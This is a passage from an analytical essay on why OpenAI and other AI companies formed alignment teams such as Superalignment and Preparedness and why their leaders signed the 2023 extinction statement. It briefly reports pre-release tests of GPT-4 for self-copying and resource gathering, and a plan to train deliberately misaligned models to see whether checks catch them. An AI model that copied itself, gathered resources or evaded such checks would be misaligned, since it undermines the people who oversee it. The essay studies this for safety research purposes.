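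These emails are better evidence than the blog because Altman didn't write them for the public. But he wrote them to Musk, a possible donor known to fear AI. By that summer Musk had given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on AI risks, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015). This was about ten times the yearly budget of either of the field's two best-known research institutes, so Musk's views mattered to anyone raising money for AI safety.

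In 2015, Altman also suggested delaying a public letter on regulation until the new lab was under way, The Decoder reports. He could then release it with a message that, now that he was building AI himself, he had been thinking about "what sort of constraints the world needs for safety". Musk agreed to everything. Altman may well have feared the technology, but he was already choosing when a statement about safety would be most useful.

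### Safety as a promise to staff

OpenAI began as a non-profit in December 2015, and its concern for safety helped it hire. A New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, quoted in the blogger Zvi's *OpenAI #16*, reports that programmers took significant pay cuts to join. Zvi concludes that the company's moral purpose was a key part of its appeal to early recruits, including Sutskever. Warning about AI could therefore save OpenAI money on salaries years before legislators took much interest.

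Staff recruited in this way can later hold a company to its promises. In OpenAI's early years, Farrow and Marantz report, executives discussed raising money by playing governments off against one another, with each country afraid to be the one that didn't pay. Greg Brockman, a co-founder, says he wasn't serious. Executives dropped the plan after several employees talked about quitting, and a former colleague said the risk of losing staff mattered more to Altman than the risk of a war. This pressure came from inside the company, but it didn't depend on what the chief executive believed.

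In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to do "the research required to make AGI safe". It feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions. It promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any project that shared its values, cared about safety and came close to building AGI first, which would typically mean a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI addressed the charter to the public, but it also gave staff and recruits commitments to hold the company to. The charter helped OpenAI raise money too, because in it the company argued that advocating safety wasn't enough, and that it had to be at the cutting edge and would need "substantial resources".

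In April 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT, Jack Clark described OpenAI's work to a congressional committee. Clark worked on policy at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic. Clark (2018) listed AI safety among the company's activities and defined it essentially as studying how to keep increasingly powerful systems predictable and interpretable. Few people outside the field had reason to notice this at the time.

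Farrow and Marantz also report that before OpenAI accepted its first investment from Microsoft in 2019, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands, headed by the charter's promise to stop competing. Altman agreed. As the deal was closing, Amodei discovered a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone. He said that "eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed". Altman says he doesn't remember Amodei confronting him about it. Amodei now runs a rival company, so his account isn't neutral. But OpenAI appears to have compromised its most demanding safety promise as soon as it conflicted with a large investment, and it hadn't needed public pressure to make that promise.

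The dispute is also the best early evidence of what Anthropic's founders believed, because Amodei made his demands inside OpenAI, before he had a company of his own to promote. He and his sister Daniela, also a founder of Anthropic, left OpenAI in 2020. *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025), presents the split as a fundamental disagreement over how seriously to take the possibility that AI could devastate civilisation. Once Anthropic existed, it had a commercial reason to emphasise the danger, since it could present itself as the principled alternative to OpenAI.

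It also recruited from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. The movement's founders listed pandemics, nuclear war and rogue AI as threats to humanity's existence. The extinction statement of 2023 groups the same three dangers, a comparison this community had known for years.

### Alignment teams in 2022

OpenAI had an alignment team well before it announced Superalignment. Jan Leike had led it since 2021, according to Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Leike had previously worked at DeepMind.

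On 24 August 2022, 98 days before ChatGPT's release, OpenAI's alignment team published its plan, *Our approach to alignment research*. The goal was to build an AI system aligned well enough to help solve all other alignment problems. In a passage reproduced in *OpenAI's Alignment Plans*, the researchers explained that they doubted they could find one method that would work for AI of any ability. They thought it was easier to judge alignment research than to produce it, so they planned to have AI systems do more and more of the research while people reviewed it.

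Superalignment had nearly the same aim. In July 2023 OpenAI said it wanted to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then run it on a large amount of compute. The team had published this central idea the previous summer, so it can't have been a response to the hearings. The four-year deadline, the promised fifth of OpenAI's compute and Sutskever's role as co-leader were new.

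DeepMind had two alignment teams in 2022, according to its recruitment notice *DeepMind is hiring for the Scalable Alignment and Alignment Teams*. The Alignment team studied how to avoid AI systems that knowingly act against their designers' wishes. The Scalable Alignment team worked on making very capable systems do what people want even when people can't easily tell what they want, for instance by removing deceptive answers that a human reader would miss.

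A member of DeepMind's safety staff estimated in 2022 that the two teams had about 20 to 25 full-time people, excluding those who worked on strategy and governance. Later figures roughly agree. In 2024, DeepMind's safety researchers said that any count from 30 to 50 was defensible, after growth of 39% in 2023 and 37% so far that year. Those figures imply about 16 to 26 people at the start of 2023.

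*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay from early 2023, put OpenAI's scalable alignment team at about seven people. The figure dates from just after ChatGPT's release and covers only one group, so OpenAI's total was probably higher. The essay also estimated that there were about 300 alignment researchers worldwide, against perhaps 100,000 people working to make AI more capable. Because teams were so small, a dozen hires could double a company's team, so growth rates for 2023 look more impressive than the number of people involved.

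Anthropic had no comparable figure because it presented the whole company as a safety project, so its safety staff was either very large or impossible to separate from everyone else. OpenAI's safety work was also hard to separate from its other work. Hao writes that several of the company's commercial successes began as safety projects, including the study of how models improve with size and the technique of training models on human feedback. That technique helped make ChatGPT pleasant to use. Early safety research therefore helped create the product that brought on the outside pressure of 2023, which reverses the causal order in the pressure model.

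Funding for AI safety was also growing before ChatGPT. Using estimates from a member of the effective altruism community and data from the foundation Open Philanthropy, Hao reports that donors connected with the movement gave more than $100 million to AI safety in both 2021 and 2022, more than double the annual average of the previous seven years. The rise partly reflected alarm at how much better GPT-3 was than GPT-2, as the capability model would predict. People on online forums encouraged others to take jobs at OpenAI and DeepMind, and newcomers rebuilt OpenAI's safety staff after Anthropic's founders left.

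In November 2022, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's largest donors and had promised to give away at least $100 million that year. The collapse made philanthropic support for AI safety less certain in the same month that ChatGPT appeared, and any increase in researchers' resources in 2023 can't have come from him.

### GPT-4 before the public saw it

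GPT-4 reportedly finished training in August 2022, the same month OpenAI published its alignment plan and about seven months before the model's release. If the date is right, insiders at OpenAI had seen a model much stronger than the one behind ChatGPT before the public had seen either model.

In an update written for the Bletchley summit, OpenAI (2023) described how outside experts tested GPT-4 before its release. They examined whether it could help people build nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons, whether it increased the risk of cyberattacks, what could go wrong when it used other software, and whether it could copy itself. Compared with ordinary search engines, GPT-4 shortened the weapons testers' research, in some cases by several hours without a loss of accuracy. But OpenAI concluded that access to GPT-4 wasn't enough by itself to let somebody build such a weapon.

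GPT-4 could explain some security flaws in short pieces of code but was poor at writing programs to exploit them. It could also write convincing fraudulent messages if testers supplied background on the target. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested early versions and found them ineffective at gathering resources and copying themselves without human help.

OpenAI published this account itself, for a meeting of governments, so it had reason to show its testing in a good light. But the results were too modest to have made anyone expect extinction. If GPT-4 alarmed insiders, the cause was more likely how quickly the models were improving than anything the testers had found. Some of the government's later requests also seem to have followed the companies' own practice, since OpenAI had already tested GPT-4 for most of the severe hazards that the voluntary commitments later listed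 for red-teaming.

OpenAI and Microsoft also shared a Deployment Safety Board, which had to approve any model above a certain capability level before either company could deploy it. The board had no say over whether to train a model. GPT-4 was the first model to qualify for its review, so the board must have existed before that model's release in March 2023, two months before the Senate hearing.

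According to Farrow and Marantz, as quoted by Zvi, Microsoft released an early version of ChatGPT in India without completing a required safety review. Zvi describes it as an early version of GPT-4. Altman had spent many hours briefing OpenAI's board without mentioning the breach, and one director, Tasha McCauley, learned of it from an employee as she left a meeting. Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, recalled that it was "just kind of completely ignored".

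The joint board's task was to settle decisions between two companies, not to satisfy outsiders, so it isn't a clear case of decoupling. The breach looks more like an ordinary case of a business that wanted to test a product quickly and ignored a check it had agreed to. Leaders may have been sincere when they created the board but still unwilling to enforce its authority.

### What 2023 could still have changed

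Early records show that the leaders' concern, the alignment teams, the plan behind Superalignment and the practice of testing models for catastrophic misuse all existed before the events of 2023. But outside pressure may still have greatly affected how publicly leaders spoke and how much they spent. Legg had shared his concern on a specialist forum and Altman had written on his own blog, while Hassabis had reassured the BBC's much larger audience. The extinction statement was a far more public warning than any of these.

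The change in spending is harder to date. Altman was already talking about funding alignment research in late 2022, so some of the money announced in July 2023 may have originated earlier. Teams were also growing before ChatGPT, helped by donors and by alarm at GPT-3, and would probably have grown somewhat in 2023 without any hearings. Any effect of outside pressure on the teams would be growth beyond that trend.

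## Why company leaders signed the extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety wrote the extinction statement, gathered the signatures and published it. David Krueger, an AI researcher then at the University of Cambridge, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he had initiated the statement, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. The heads of the AI companies decided only whether to sign. The organisers and their critics gave very different accounts of why the executives signed.

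### Gathering the signatures

The statement, which calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", is 22 words long. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said he kept it short so that experts who disagreed about particular risks and remedies could still sign, as Roose (2023) reports in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. Hendrycks thought that "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message, and he told Fortune that people "might object to small details" in a longer text.

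The statement was short and called for no specific action, so people with opposed views on policy could sign it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who had warned about AI for two decades, signed it after declining to sign the pause letter, as Worley noted in *Statement on AI Risk* (2023). Yudkowsky thought the pause letter asked for too little, while Altman, who also signed the statement, objected to the way the letter called for a pause.

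Roose reports that the organisers first showed the statement to a few well-known experts. One was Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, who had left Google that month so he could speak more freely. The statement then reached several of the major AI companies, where some employees signed. If researchers signed before their chief executive, refusing would have been awkward for the executive, so some of the pressure on executives may have come from their own staff.

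The Center for AI Safety confirmed signatories by email or personal contact. They included Altman, Hassabis, Amodei, Microsoft's Kevin Scott, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Hinton and Bengio had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Meta's Yann LeCun. The center pointed out in its 30 May press release that "leaders from Meta have not signed".

The list of signatories on the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* page does not reliably show who had signed when the statement was released, because the organisers have updated it since. It describes two signatories as co-founders of xAI, a company that Elon Musk announced in July 2023, after the statement's release.

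### Worries that leaders had kept private

In a short preamble, the organisers wrote that experts, journalists, policymakers and the public were increasingly discussing AI's risks, but that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe ones. They wanted to make that easier and to create common knowledge of how many experts were worried. In game theory, something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. An executive may privately fear catastrophe, and suspect that rivals do too, but stay silent because nobody wants to be the only one to say so.

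Suppose ten executives fear catastrophe equally but differ in caution. One would sign alone, another only after one person had signed, another only after two had, and so on up to nine. All ten end up signing. But if the boldest executive also wanted one other person to go first, nobody would sign. A small change in how risky it seems to speak out can therefore greatly change what people say without changing what they believe.

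Hendrycks told Roose that the statement was a "coming-out" for some industry leaders who had previously voiced their concerns only in private. He called it a common misconception that there were only "a handful of doomers". He did not tell Roose why these leaders had become more willing to speak publicly. If the attention that followed ChatGPT made it safer to express a belief they already held, outside pressure was a cause of the risk statements even though the fear was sincere.

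Hendrycks wanted the concern to look widespread, and he did not name the leaders he meant. His description doesn't fit Altman, who had warned of extinction on his blog in 2015 and called for regulation in Senate testimony two weeks before the statement. In the week before it, Altman and two OpenAI colleagues had proposed an international AI safety body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It fits Hassabis better, since he had been much milder in public.

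At least one prominent signatory, Hinton, had also changed his mind about when machines would become smarter than people. He had thought this was 30 to 50 years away or more, but by 2023 he no longer did, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9*. Better AI systems seem to have changed his estimate, which fits the capability model, and leaving Google let him discuss it freely. By then he was a scientist with no company to run, so his case doesn't settle why the chief executives signed.

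### The charge of marketing

Many commentators thought the leaders were advertising. In March, before the statement was published, the technology columnist Brian Merchant had written that for someone in Altman's position, "apocalyptic doomsaying about the terrifying power of AI serves ...". The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) repeated the line in its report on the statement. An essay in Undark, a science magazine, similarly argued that AI scientists could persuade the public that their work was important by claiming it might end human existence. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* made the same argument about a post in which Altman called the move to superintelligence perhaps the most important, hopeful and scary project in history.

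This suspicion is reasonable because warning that a product is dangerous also implies that it is powerful. An investor who believes a company's next model could threaten humanity may also believe it could replace many workers. The statement let executives claim their products were powerful without promising anything, and Fortune's David Meyer thought its lack of detail was "no doubt a big draw" for Altman and Amodei.

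But companies rarely advertise by warning that their work could be catastrophic. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, called the statement "without precedent", IT Brew reports, and asked when technology entrepreneurs had ever told the public that their work could wipe out the human race. Such a claim may impress investors, but it could also frighten customers and invite regulation. If it were simply good advertising, we would expect every large AI company to use it. Meta's leaders did not sign, and the organisers' list of prominent signatories includes Microsoft's chief technology officer and chief scientific officer but not its chief executive, Satya Nadella. Altman also began giving such warnings before he had an AI product to sell, so marketing can't be the origin of his view, though it may have made him more willing to sign in 2023.

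### The charge of distraction

Other critics worried about what the statement left out. Emily Bender, a computational linguist, wrote that people should be concerned about the "real harms" companies were doing in the name of AI, "not abt Skynet", the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films. Meyer was more worried that AI would slowly damage society, as social media had, and pointed out that the statement didn't mention this.

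The Undark essay explains why a company might prefer to talk about extinction. Its author expected action on extinction risk to consist of vague white papers, workshops and donations to friendly laboratories, a "pittance" compared with the cost of reversing AI's effects on jobs, inequality and the environment. If so, a company could look responsible at little cost by focusing on the more distant danger.

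The government's earlier requests lend this argument some support. On 4 April, President Biden said that technology companies were responsible for making their products safe before release, and called for limits on the personal data they collect. His example of harm was social media's effect on young people, according to The White House's *Remarks by President Biden in Meeting with the President’s Council of Advisors* (2023). Eight weeks later, the companies' leaders signed a warning about extinction instead. Outside pressure might explain why they spoke, but it doesn't easily explain why they spoke about extinction, unless they chose the subject because it was less burdensome for them or because they believed the warning.

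The organisers replied that one concern need not crowd out another. In their press release, they called it crucial to address the harms people were already suffering. In their newsletter a week later, they argued that different risks often have the same remedies. They cited a proposal from the AI Now Institute, a research group that concentrates on present harms, to make developers legally liable for what their systems do, which would cover both copyright infringement and the creation of chemical weapons. Bill McKibben, a climate campaigner, signed despite having an obvious reason to fear distraction. He told Fortune that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped it might deal with one of these challenges in time.

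Evidence on whether the distraction happened is mixed. An analysis by the Tow Center, which studies journalism, found that existential risks got disproportionate coverage at the expense of more ordinary ones, according to IT Brew. But the studies of English-language and Swedish news described earlier found that most of the growth concerned fraud and other near-term abuses. American officials evidently didn't forget these problems either, since the voluntary commitments, seven weeks after the statement, also covered bias, privacy and AI-generated images.

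In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of its compute to alignment, which would also have been a large amount if the company delivered it.

### The charge of seeking favourable rules

The most common objection to the statement on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, was regulatory capture, according to the discussion under *Statement on AI Extinction*, the Effective Altruism Forum post announcing it. Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control over the rules that should restrain it. A commenter in that discussion quoted The Telegraph's version of the argument about raising rivals' costs, in which large companies can manage heavy regulation but it can put a new entrant out of business.

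Altman supported rules that would require makers of large, advanced models to obtain a government licence. His opponents thought this could give a few companies a de facto monopoly, and TechSpot reported the claim that he wanted to stifle his rivals. Yet when the European Union proposed its own rules, he threatened to withdraw OpenAI from Europe, then partly retracted the threat, as DW reported in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). Supporting regulation in general while resisting an actual law made him look as if he wanted to write the law himself, though he could have sincerely thought that the European rules targeted the wrong dangers.

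Alex Kantrowitz, a technology writer, saw a tactic that Facebook had used before, when it asked for regulation and so gained a say in how governments wrote it. He noted that the Center for AI Safety's funding was opaque and speculated that the media campaign might be linked to executives' calls for rules. The center did not immediately answer the Los Angeles Times' question about its funders. But Kantrowitz offered no evidence of a link, and if the purpose was to promote licensing, it is hard to explain why the organisers left out every policy proposal.

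The most popular defence of the statement was that most signatories were academics with no product to sell. The press release lists professors of computer science, law, climate science and the study of pandemics, including some at Chinese universities. Most of them would not have benefited from American licensing of large models. This is strong evidence that the statement was more than a company project.

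The signatures of academics, such as climate scientists, are weak evidence of why company leaders like Sam Altman signed. The two groups also overlapped. David Silver, for instance, worked at both Google DeepMind and University College London. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that professors can have a self-interested motive too, because signing a statement about extinction lets them avoid addressing the present harms their own work contributes to.

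By November, Kantrowitz had a more careful version of his argument. In *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* (2023), he allowed that the people who warned of extinction might have reached their conclusions in good faith, but thought that others were exploiting them. The warnings stood to help large companies and hurt developers of open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. This argument could hold without a conspiracy, and even if the campaign's organisers were sincere, as long as a few executives noticed that the campaign suited them.

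Commercial interest could also explain why Meta's leaders didn't sign. Meta gave its models away, so a licensing system that restricted open models would have hurt it more than OpenAI. But Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, had argued publicly against fears of extinction, so disbelief would explain his missing signature equally well.

### What a signature shows about belief

Signing took little effort and did not commit anyone to act. It also put a leader's name beside those of Hinton, Bengio and the heads of rival companies. Someone with no fear of extinction could have signed for the publicity, to please worried staff or to look responsible before the next hearing.

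Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 50% chance that a given executive fears catastrophe, that 90% of executives who fear it would sign a vague sentence, and that 60% of those who don't would sign too. By Bayes' rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, a signature raises the chance that the executive is afraid to only 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30), or 60%. A refusal is stronger evidence, since it lowers the chance to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20), or 20%.

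When executives agree to a promise that would hurt their company, that is strong evidence that they are afraid, but refusing is only weak evidence that they aren't. If 30% of fearful executives would agree to a long pause in training, and only 3% of the others would, then agreeing raises the chance that an executive is afraid from 50% to about 91%. Refusing lowers it only to about 42%, since most fearful executives would refuse too. Few heads of the largest companies signed the pause letter, but on these figures that is little evidence of whether they were afraid. They may have worried that a less careful rival would keep training.

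The calculation assumes that the organisers asked everybody, which they may not have done. Musk had warned about AI for years and had signed the pause letter, but he was not among the signatories when the statement was released. Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum guessed that the organisers hadn't approached him or that he was too controversial. Executives at Meta and Amazon may not have been asked either, so their absence doesn't necessarily mean they disagreed with the statement. LeCun is an exception, because his views were well known. Calls for costly action can also be self-interested. After the pause letter appeared, the press reported that Musk was backing a competitor to ChatGPT.

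The signatures add little to what is known about the beliefs of leaders whose earlier views are on record. Altman's 2015 blog posts and Amodei's dispute with him over Microsoft's investment in 2019 are better evidence. The signatures do show that by May 2023 these leaders expected a public warning of extinction to do their companies little harm.

### How governments responded

The clearest response came from Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, who shared the statement on Twitter and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this". He had also pressed AI companies to put guardrails in place. Five months later, in a speech shortly before the Bletchley summit, he quoted the statement and warned that humanity "could lose control of AI completely", according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #25*. Sunak had other reasons for interest, including his government's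 papers on chemical and biological weapons. But when he quoted the statement, the companies' leaders couldn't dismiss it as alarmist, because they had signed it.

The effect is harder to find in Washington. The White House had been cautious after the pause letter. Its press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, did not say whether it would urge Congress to regulate AI, Fox News reported in *White House responds to concerns about AI development*. The organisers recalled that she had laughed at the idea of extinction, and they presented a new federal research plan, which called for work on "existential risk" from artificial general intelligence, as a change in attitude.

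The contrast is real, but the statement is unlikely to have caused it. The organisers cited the plan only a week after publishing the statement, and a federal agency could hardly have written and approved it in that time. Other officials had spoken gravely about AI before the statement. In April Jen Easterly, who ran the federal cybersecurity agency, called AI probably the biggest issue of the century and compared it with nuclear weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Leading AI Experts Warn on Risk of Extinction*.

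Biden's public position also stayed much the same. On 4 May, the day the four company heads visited the White House, he wrote that to seize AI's opportunities "we must first mitigate its risks" (Smithsonian Magazine, *White House Urges A.I. Leaders to Consider the Technology’s Risks*). When reporters asked Jean-Pierre about the extinction statement four weeks later, she answered in almost the same words.

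The statement may have mattered more by changing who could raise the subject of extinction. One signatory, commenting on a copy of *Statement on AI Extinction* on the forum Less Wrong, wrote that ChatGPT had made people take seriously the idea that AI could be very capable, and that the statement had made them take the risk of extinction seriously. The signatory almost always showed the text and a selection of its signatories when speaking to charities, business leaders or government officials. The online list also includes Ted Lieu, a member of Congress, so at least one signatory could help regulate AI.

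Public worry was already high before the statement appeared. Its press release cited a recent poll in which 61% of Americans said that AI threatened humanity's future. Earlier warnings from insiders, including those in the pause letter, may have contributed to this worry. The leaders signed while outside pressure was rising, and their signatures then added to the pressure that campaigners and at least one prime minister could apply.

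## How OpenAI came to set up Superalignment and Preparedness

OpenAI gave different reasons for its two new safety teams. In July 2023 it announced Superalignment as a response to the danger of superintelligence and mentioned no government request. In October it introduced Preparedness by citing the upcoming British summit and its promises to the White House. Years later Jan Leike, who had co-led Superalignment, said the team had also helped OpenAI keep its staff, a motive neither announcement mentions.

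### Superalignment as OpenAI announced it

OpenAI based its case for Superalignment on the limits of its own training methods. It trained its models partly on human feedback, which works only if people can tell a good answer from a bad one. OpenAI thought that people couldn't reliably supervise a superintelligence, an AI much smarter than they are, and that one could arrive within the decade. It focused the work on superintelligence rather than human-level AI because it couldn't predict how fast the technology would develop and preferred to prepare for the harder case.

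To train the automated alignment researcher that OpenAI wanted, the team would use other AI systems to help people judge work that was too difficult for them to judge alone. It would then search automatically for bad behaviour and for suspicious patterns inside the model. Finally, it would deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its checks caught them.

In announcing Superalignment, OpenAI came closest to discussing politics when it wrote that managing the risks would require "new institutions for governance". It also separated the team's work from the harms that reporters and legislators were mostly asking about, explaining that other groups at the company were already working on misuse, disinformation, bias and overreliance on chatbots. As with the extinction statement, outside pressure doesn't easily explain OpenAI's choice of subject for the team.

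The post also doesn't mention the White House, but this is weaker evidence. OpenAI was very likely already discussing the voluntary commitments, and a company in private talks with a government has good reason not to mention them. The post was also a job advertisement. In three places, OpenAI asked machine learning researchers to apply, and it told those who had never worked on alignment that "this is your time to make the switch". These readers would probably care more about the importance of the problem than about OpenAI's relations with Washington.

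Leike gave a similar account soon afterwards in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), a podcast interview published on 27 July. Asked what the team was for, he said it aimed to solve the alignment of superintelligence by mid-2027 and was hiring many people. He did not mention governments or keeping staff in that answer, but he headed a team that was still recruiting, so he had little reason to discuss his managers' other motives.

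In the interview, Leike divided alignment research into two kinds of task. One was ordinary machine learning engineering, such as writing code, running experiments and reading the results. The other was particular to alignment, such as deciding which experiments would help people supervise AI. He expected the industry to automate the first kind anyway, so his team would concentrate on automating the second. He wanted machines to do 99% or even 99.9% of the tasks. If people had to do only one task in a hundred, the same number of researchers could produce about a hundred times as much.

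Leike accepted that a model able to do alignment research could also do research that made AI more capable. He thought alignment would still benefit more, because far fewer people worked on it, so the same amount of automated help would make a bigger difference.

This overlap gave OpenAI a possible commercial reason to approve the team. An AI company would value a machine that could run AI experiments, even if none of its managers feared extinction. Leike presented the project differently, saying that an automated alignment researcher, unlike a chatbot, would only have to be useful to OpenAI and would not have to compete in the market. Still, managers could have supported the project for different reasons, so their approval doesn't show that they feared extinction.

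### Older staff and older plans

Most of the earlier alignment team joined Superalignment, along with researchers from elsewhere in the company. According to AIwire, the earlier team had worked on training AI with human feedback, training AI to help people evaluate other AI, and training AI to do alignment research. The last of these became Superalignment's main goal.

Superalignment's two leaders, Leike and Sutskever, had also worked together before. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist on leave from his university and a member of the team, wrote in a May 2024 blog post, *Openness on OpenAI*, that the two had recruited him to the company and served as his "bosses" there. His two-year leave was due to end in 2024, so it must have begun in 2022, probably well before ChatGPT came out at the end of November. Sutskever formally became co-leader in July 2023, but he was helping to hire researchers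 for this work about a year earlier.

Aaronson admired both men and was writing in sadness at Leike's resignation, so he had reason to praise them. But he mentioned only in passing who had recruited him and for how long, and neither detail favours any explanation of why the team existed. His account counts against the idea that OpenAI put its chief scientist's name on alignment work only after the hearings began.

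### From a prize to an in-house team

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described how Altman came to propose the superalignment team in their April 2026 New Yorker article *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?*, which is excerpted in Zvi's commentary. They reported that in late 2022 Altman was attracting recruits partly by talking about large investments in safety, including the idea of endowing a prize. In several meetings in the spring of 2023, he "seemed to waver", stopped talking about the prize and argued for an in-house "superalignment team" instead.

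Zvi dates Altman's earlier offer only to late 2022, so Altman could have made it shortly before ChatGPT's release on 30 November or up to a month after. The exact date matters less because political pressure built up over the months following the release. Even in December, reporters were writing about ChatGPT but few legislators were threatening to regulate it.

He probably also knew much more than the public about what was coming, because OpenAI had reportedly already trained GPT-4. His interest in funding alignment at that point therefore fits both the capability model and the belief model, but outside pressure explains it poorly.

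The spring meetings took place around the time of GPT-4's release, the pause letter, the White House meeting and Altman's Senate testimony. In October, OpenAI defined its pledge as a fifth of the compute it had secured "by June 2023", which suggests that it settled the terms around June. Outside pressure could therefore have influenced Altman's decision to set up a team, though it can hardly have prompted his first offer.

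But outside pressure doesn't explain why Altman preferred a team to a prize. A large prize would have been at least as visible to journalists and senators, and outsiders could have checked whether OpenAI paid it. The money would also have gone to whoever solved the problem, including researchers at universities or rival companies. A team keeps the researchers and their results inside the company and lets managers decide each month how much to spend. The change from prize to team therefore suggests a motive within the company, such as controlling costs or keeping staff.

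Farrow and Marantz had reasons to look for an unflattering story. Their article is about whether Altman can be trusted, and reporters who study a man's honesty will naturally collect the promises he didn't keep. In *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare, Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026) discuss the article as an account of how he sells his products to investors, regulators and world leaders. Zvi, himself a severe critic of Altman, judged the article mostly fair but thought it sometimes framed events to look suspicious. The phrase "seemed to waver" is an example, because another writer could say that Altman had thought of something better.

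### Keeping researchers

Leike told Farrow and Marantz that Superalignment, or the promise of compute that came with it, "was a pretty effective retention tool". Researchers who feared that AI might escape human control had a reason to stay at OpenAI if it was about to spend heavily on preventing this.

Leike's remark describes the team's effect more clearly than its purpose. He was in a good position to know whether the announcement kept people at OpenAI, but he could only report or infer what Altman intended. A benefit that managers noticed afterwards would not explain why they created the team. It is unclear from the quotation alone whether Leike meant the team's effect or its purpose.

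Leike also made the remark almost three years after the announcement and after a public quarrel. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports that he resigned in May 2024, complaining that OpenAI had put safety behind "shiny products". He then joined Anthropic, a competitor. Farrow and Marantz also report that OpenAI delivered only a small part of the promised compute. If Leike believed that OpenAI had misled him, he may well have come to see the original promise as manipulation. On the other hand, the remark doesn't flatter Leike either, since he had been the public face of the team and had urged others to join it.

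Other evidence makes a retention motive plausible. OpenAI's early recruits accepted pay cuts, and executives dropped a fundraising plan when employees talked about quitting. Zvi thinks Altman may have spoken candidly about AI's dangers for longer than was good for the business, but adds that Altman may simply have been following his incentives if he had to worry about losing employees. At a trial in May 2026, Sutskever said he had turned down $6 million a year at Google to join OpenAI, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). Competitors could offer researchers like him more money, so OpenAI needed to give them something besides money.

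Altman seems to have understood that the safety teams' approval mattered to other employees. In February 2024, many OpenAI employees learned from the Wall Street Journal that he was planning a chip venture costing trillions of dollars. Altman told an internal meeting that the safety teams had been "looped in". Farrow and Marantz report that Leike then messaged him, urging him not to suggest falsely that the effort had been approved. On this account, Altman used the safety teams to reassure his own staff about a project the teams hadn't examined, as Meyer and Rowan's theory would predict.

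Retention doesn't fit neatly into the models set out earlier. Researchers who might resign are not part of outside pressure, and a chief executive could set up a team to keep those he can't easily replace even if he doesn't share their fears. The employees' belief would then be a cause of the team. This comes close to the release model, except that the risk of resignations, rather than outside pressure, persuades managers to fund the team.

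Outside pressure might have made the threat of resignations more serious. After ChatGPT, other companies wanted to hire the same few researchers, and the pause letter and scientists' public warnings about extinction may have made some employees more uneasy about their work. This is a guess, since Leike didn't say in his remark why OpenAI needed a retention tool in 2023. The company had faced the same problem years before AI drew much public interest, so it might have needed one anyway.

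A promise of future compute is unusually well suited to retaining researchers. OpenAI promised to spend the compute over four years, but researchers who believed the promise would have had a reason to stay as soon as they heard it. The company therefore got some of the benefit before it had spent much. The promise was also much easier to leave unfunded than a bonus scheme that paid out at the end of each year would have been.

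### Testimony under oath

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which claimed that it had betrayed its charitable mission, came to trial in 2026. Testimony could have shown whether Altman or Sutskever gave the same explanation under oath, but the lawyers had little reason to ask how the safety teams began. ABC News reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers warned them early on, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence."

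Sutskever would have been the best witness, because he co-led Superalignment and was OpenAI's chief scientist when Altman proposed it. In an October 2025 deposition, lawyers questioned him at length about his part in Altman's brief dismissal in November 2023. Asked why he left OpenAI the following year, he said that he had a new vision that suited a new company better. He did not mention the team or OpenAI's promises to it in that answer, though a witness who answers a short question may leave out a great deal.

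At the trial Sutskever estimated that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, so he would lose money if his testimony damaged the company. Leike has a reason to criticise it. If Sutskever had described Superalignment as a way of keeping staff, his account would therefore have been stronger evidence than Leike's.

Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified about the end of the safety teams rather than why OpenAI set them up, so her testimony is useful mainly as a warning about memory. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported her as saying that she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would dissolve its AGI Readiness team and disband Superalignment too. But Aaronson had written in May 2024, a week after Leike resigned, that OpenAI was already splitting up Superalignment. Either Campbell misremembered or the newspaper misreported her. If accounts from 2026 can get the date of such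 a prominent event wrong by half a year, they are hardly more reliable about what Altman wanted in the spring of 2023.

### Preparedness and the October deadline

Governments featured prominently in OpenAI's October announcement from its first paragraph. OpenAI said it had joined other companies in July in making voluntary commitments, which covered the same severe risks as the British summit. On 26 October, less than a week before delegates met at Bletchley, it announced the Preparedness team and published a report on its progress as one of its "contributions to the Summit".

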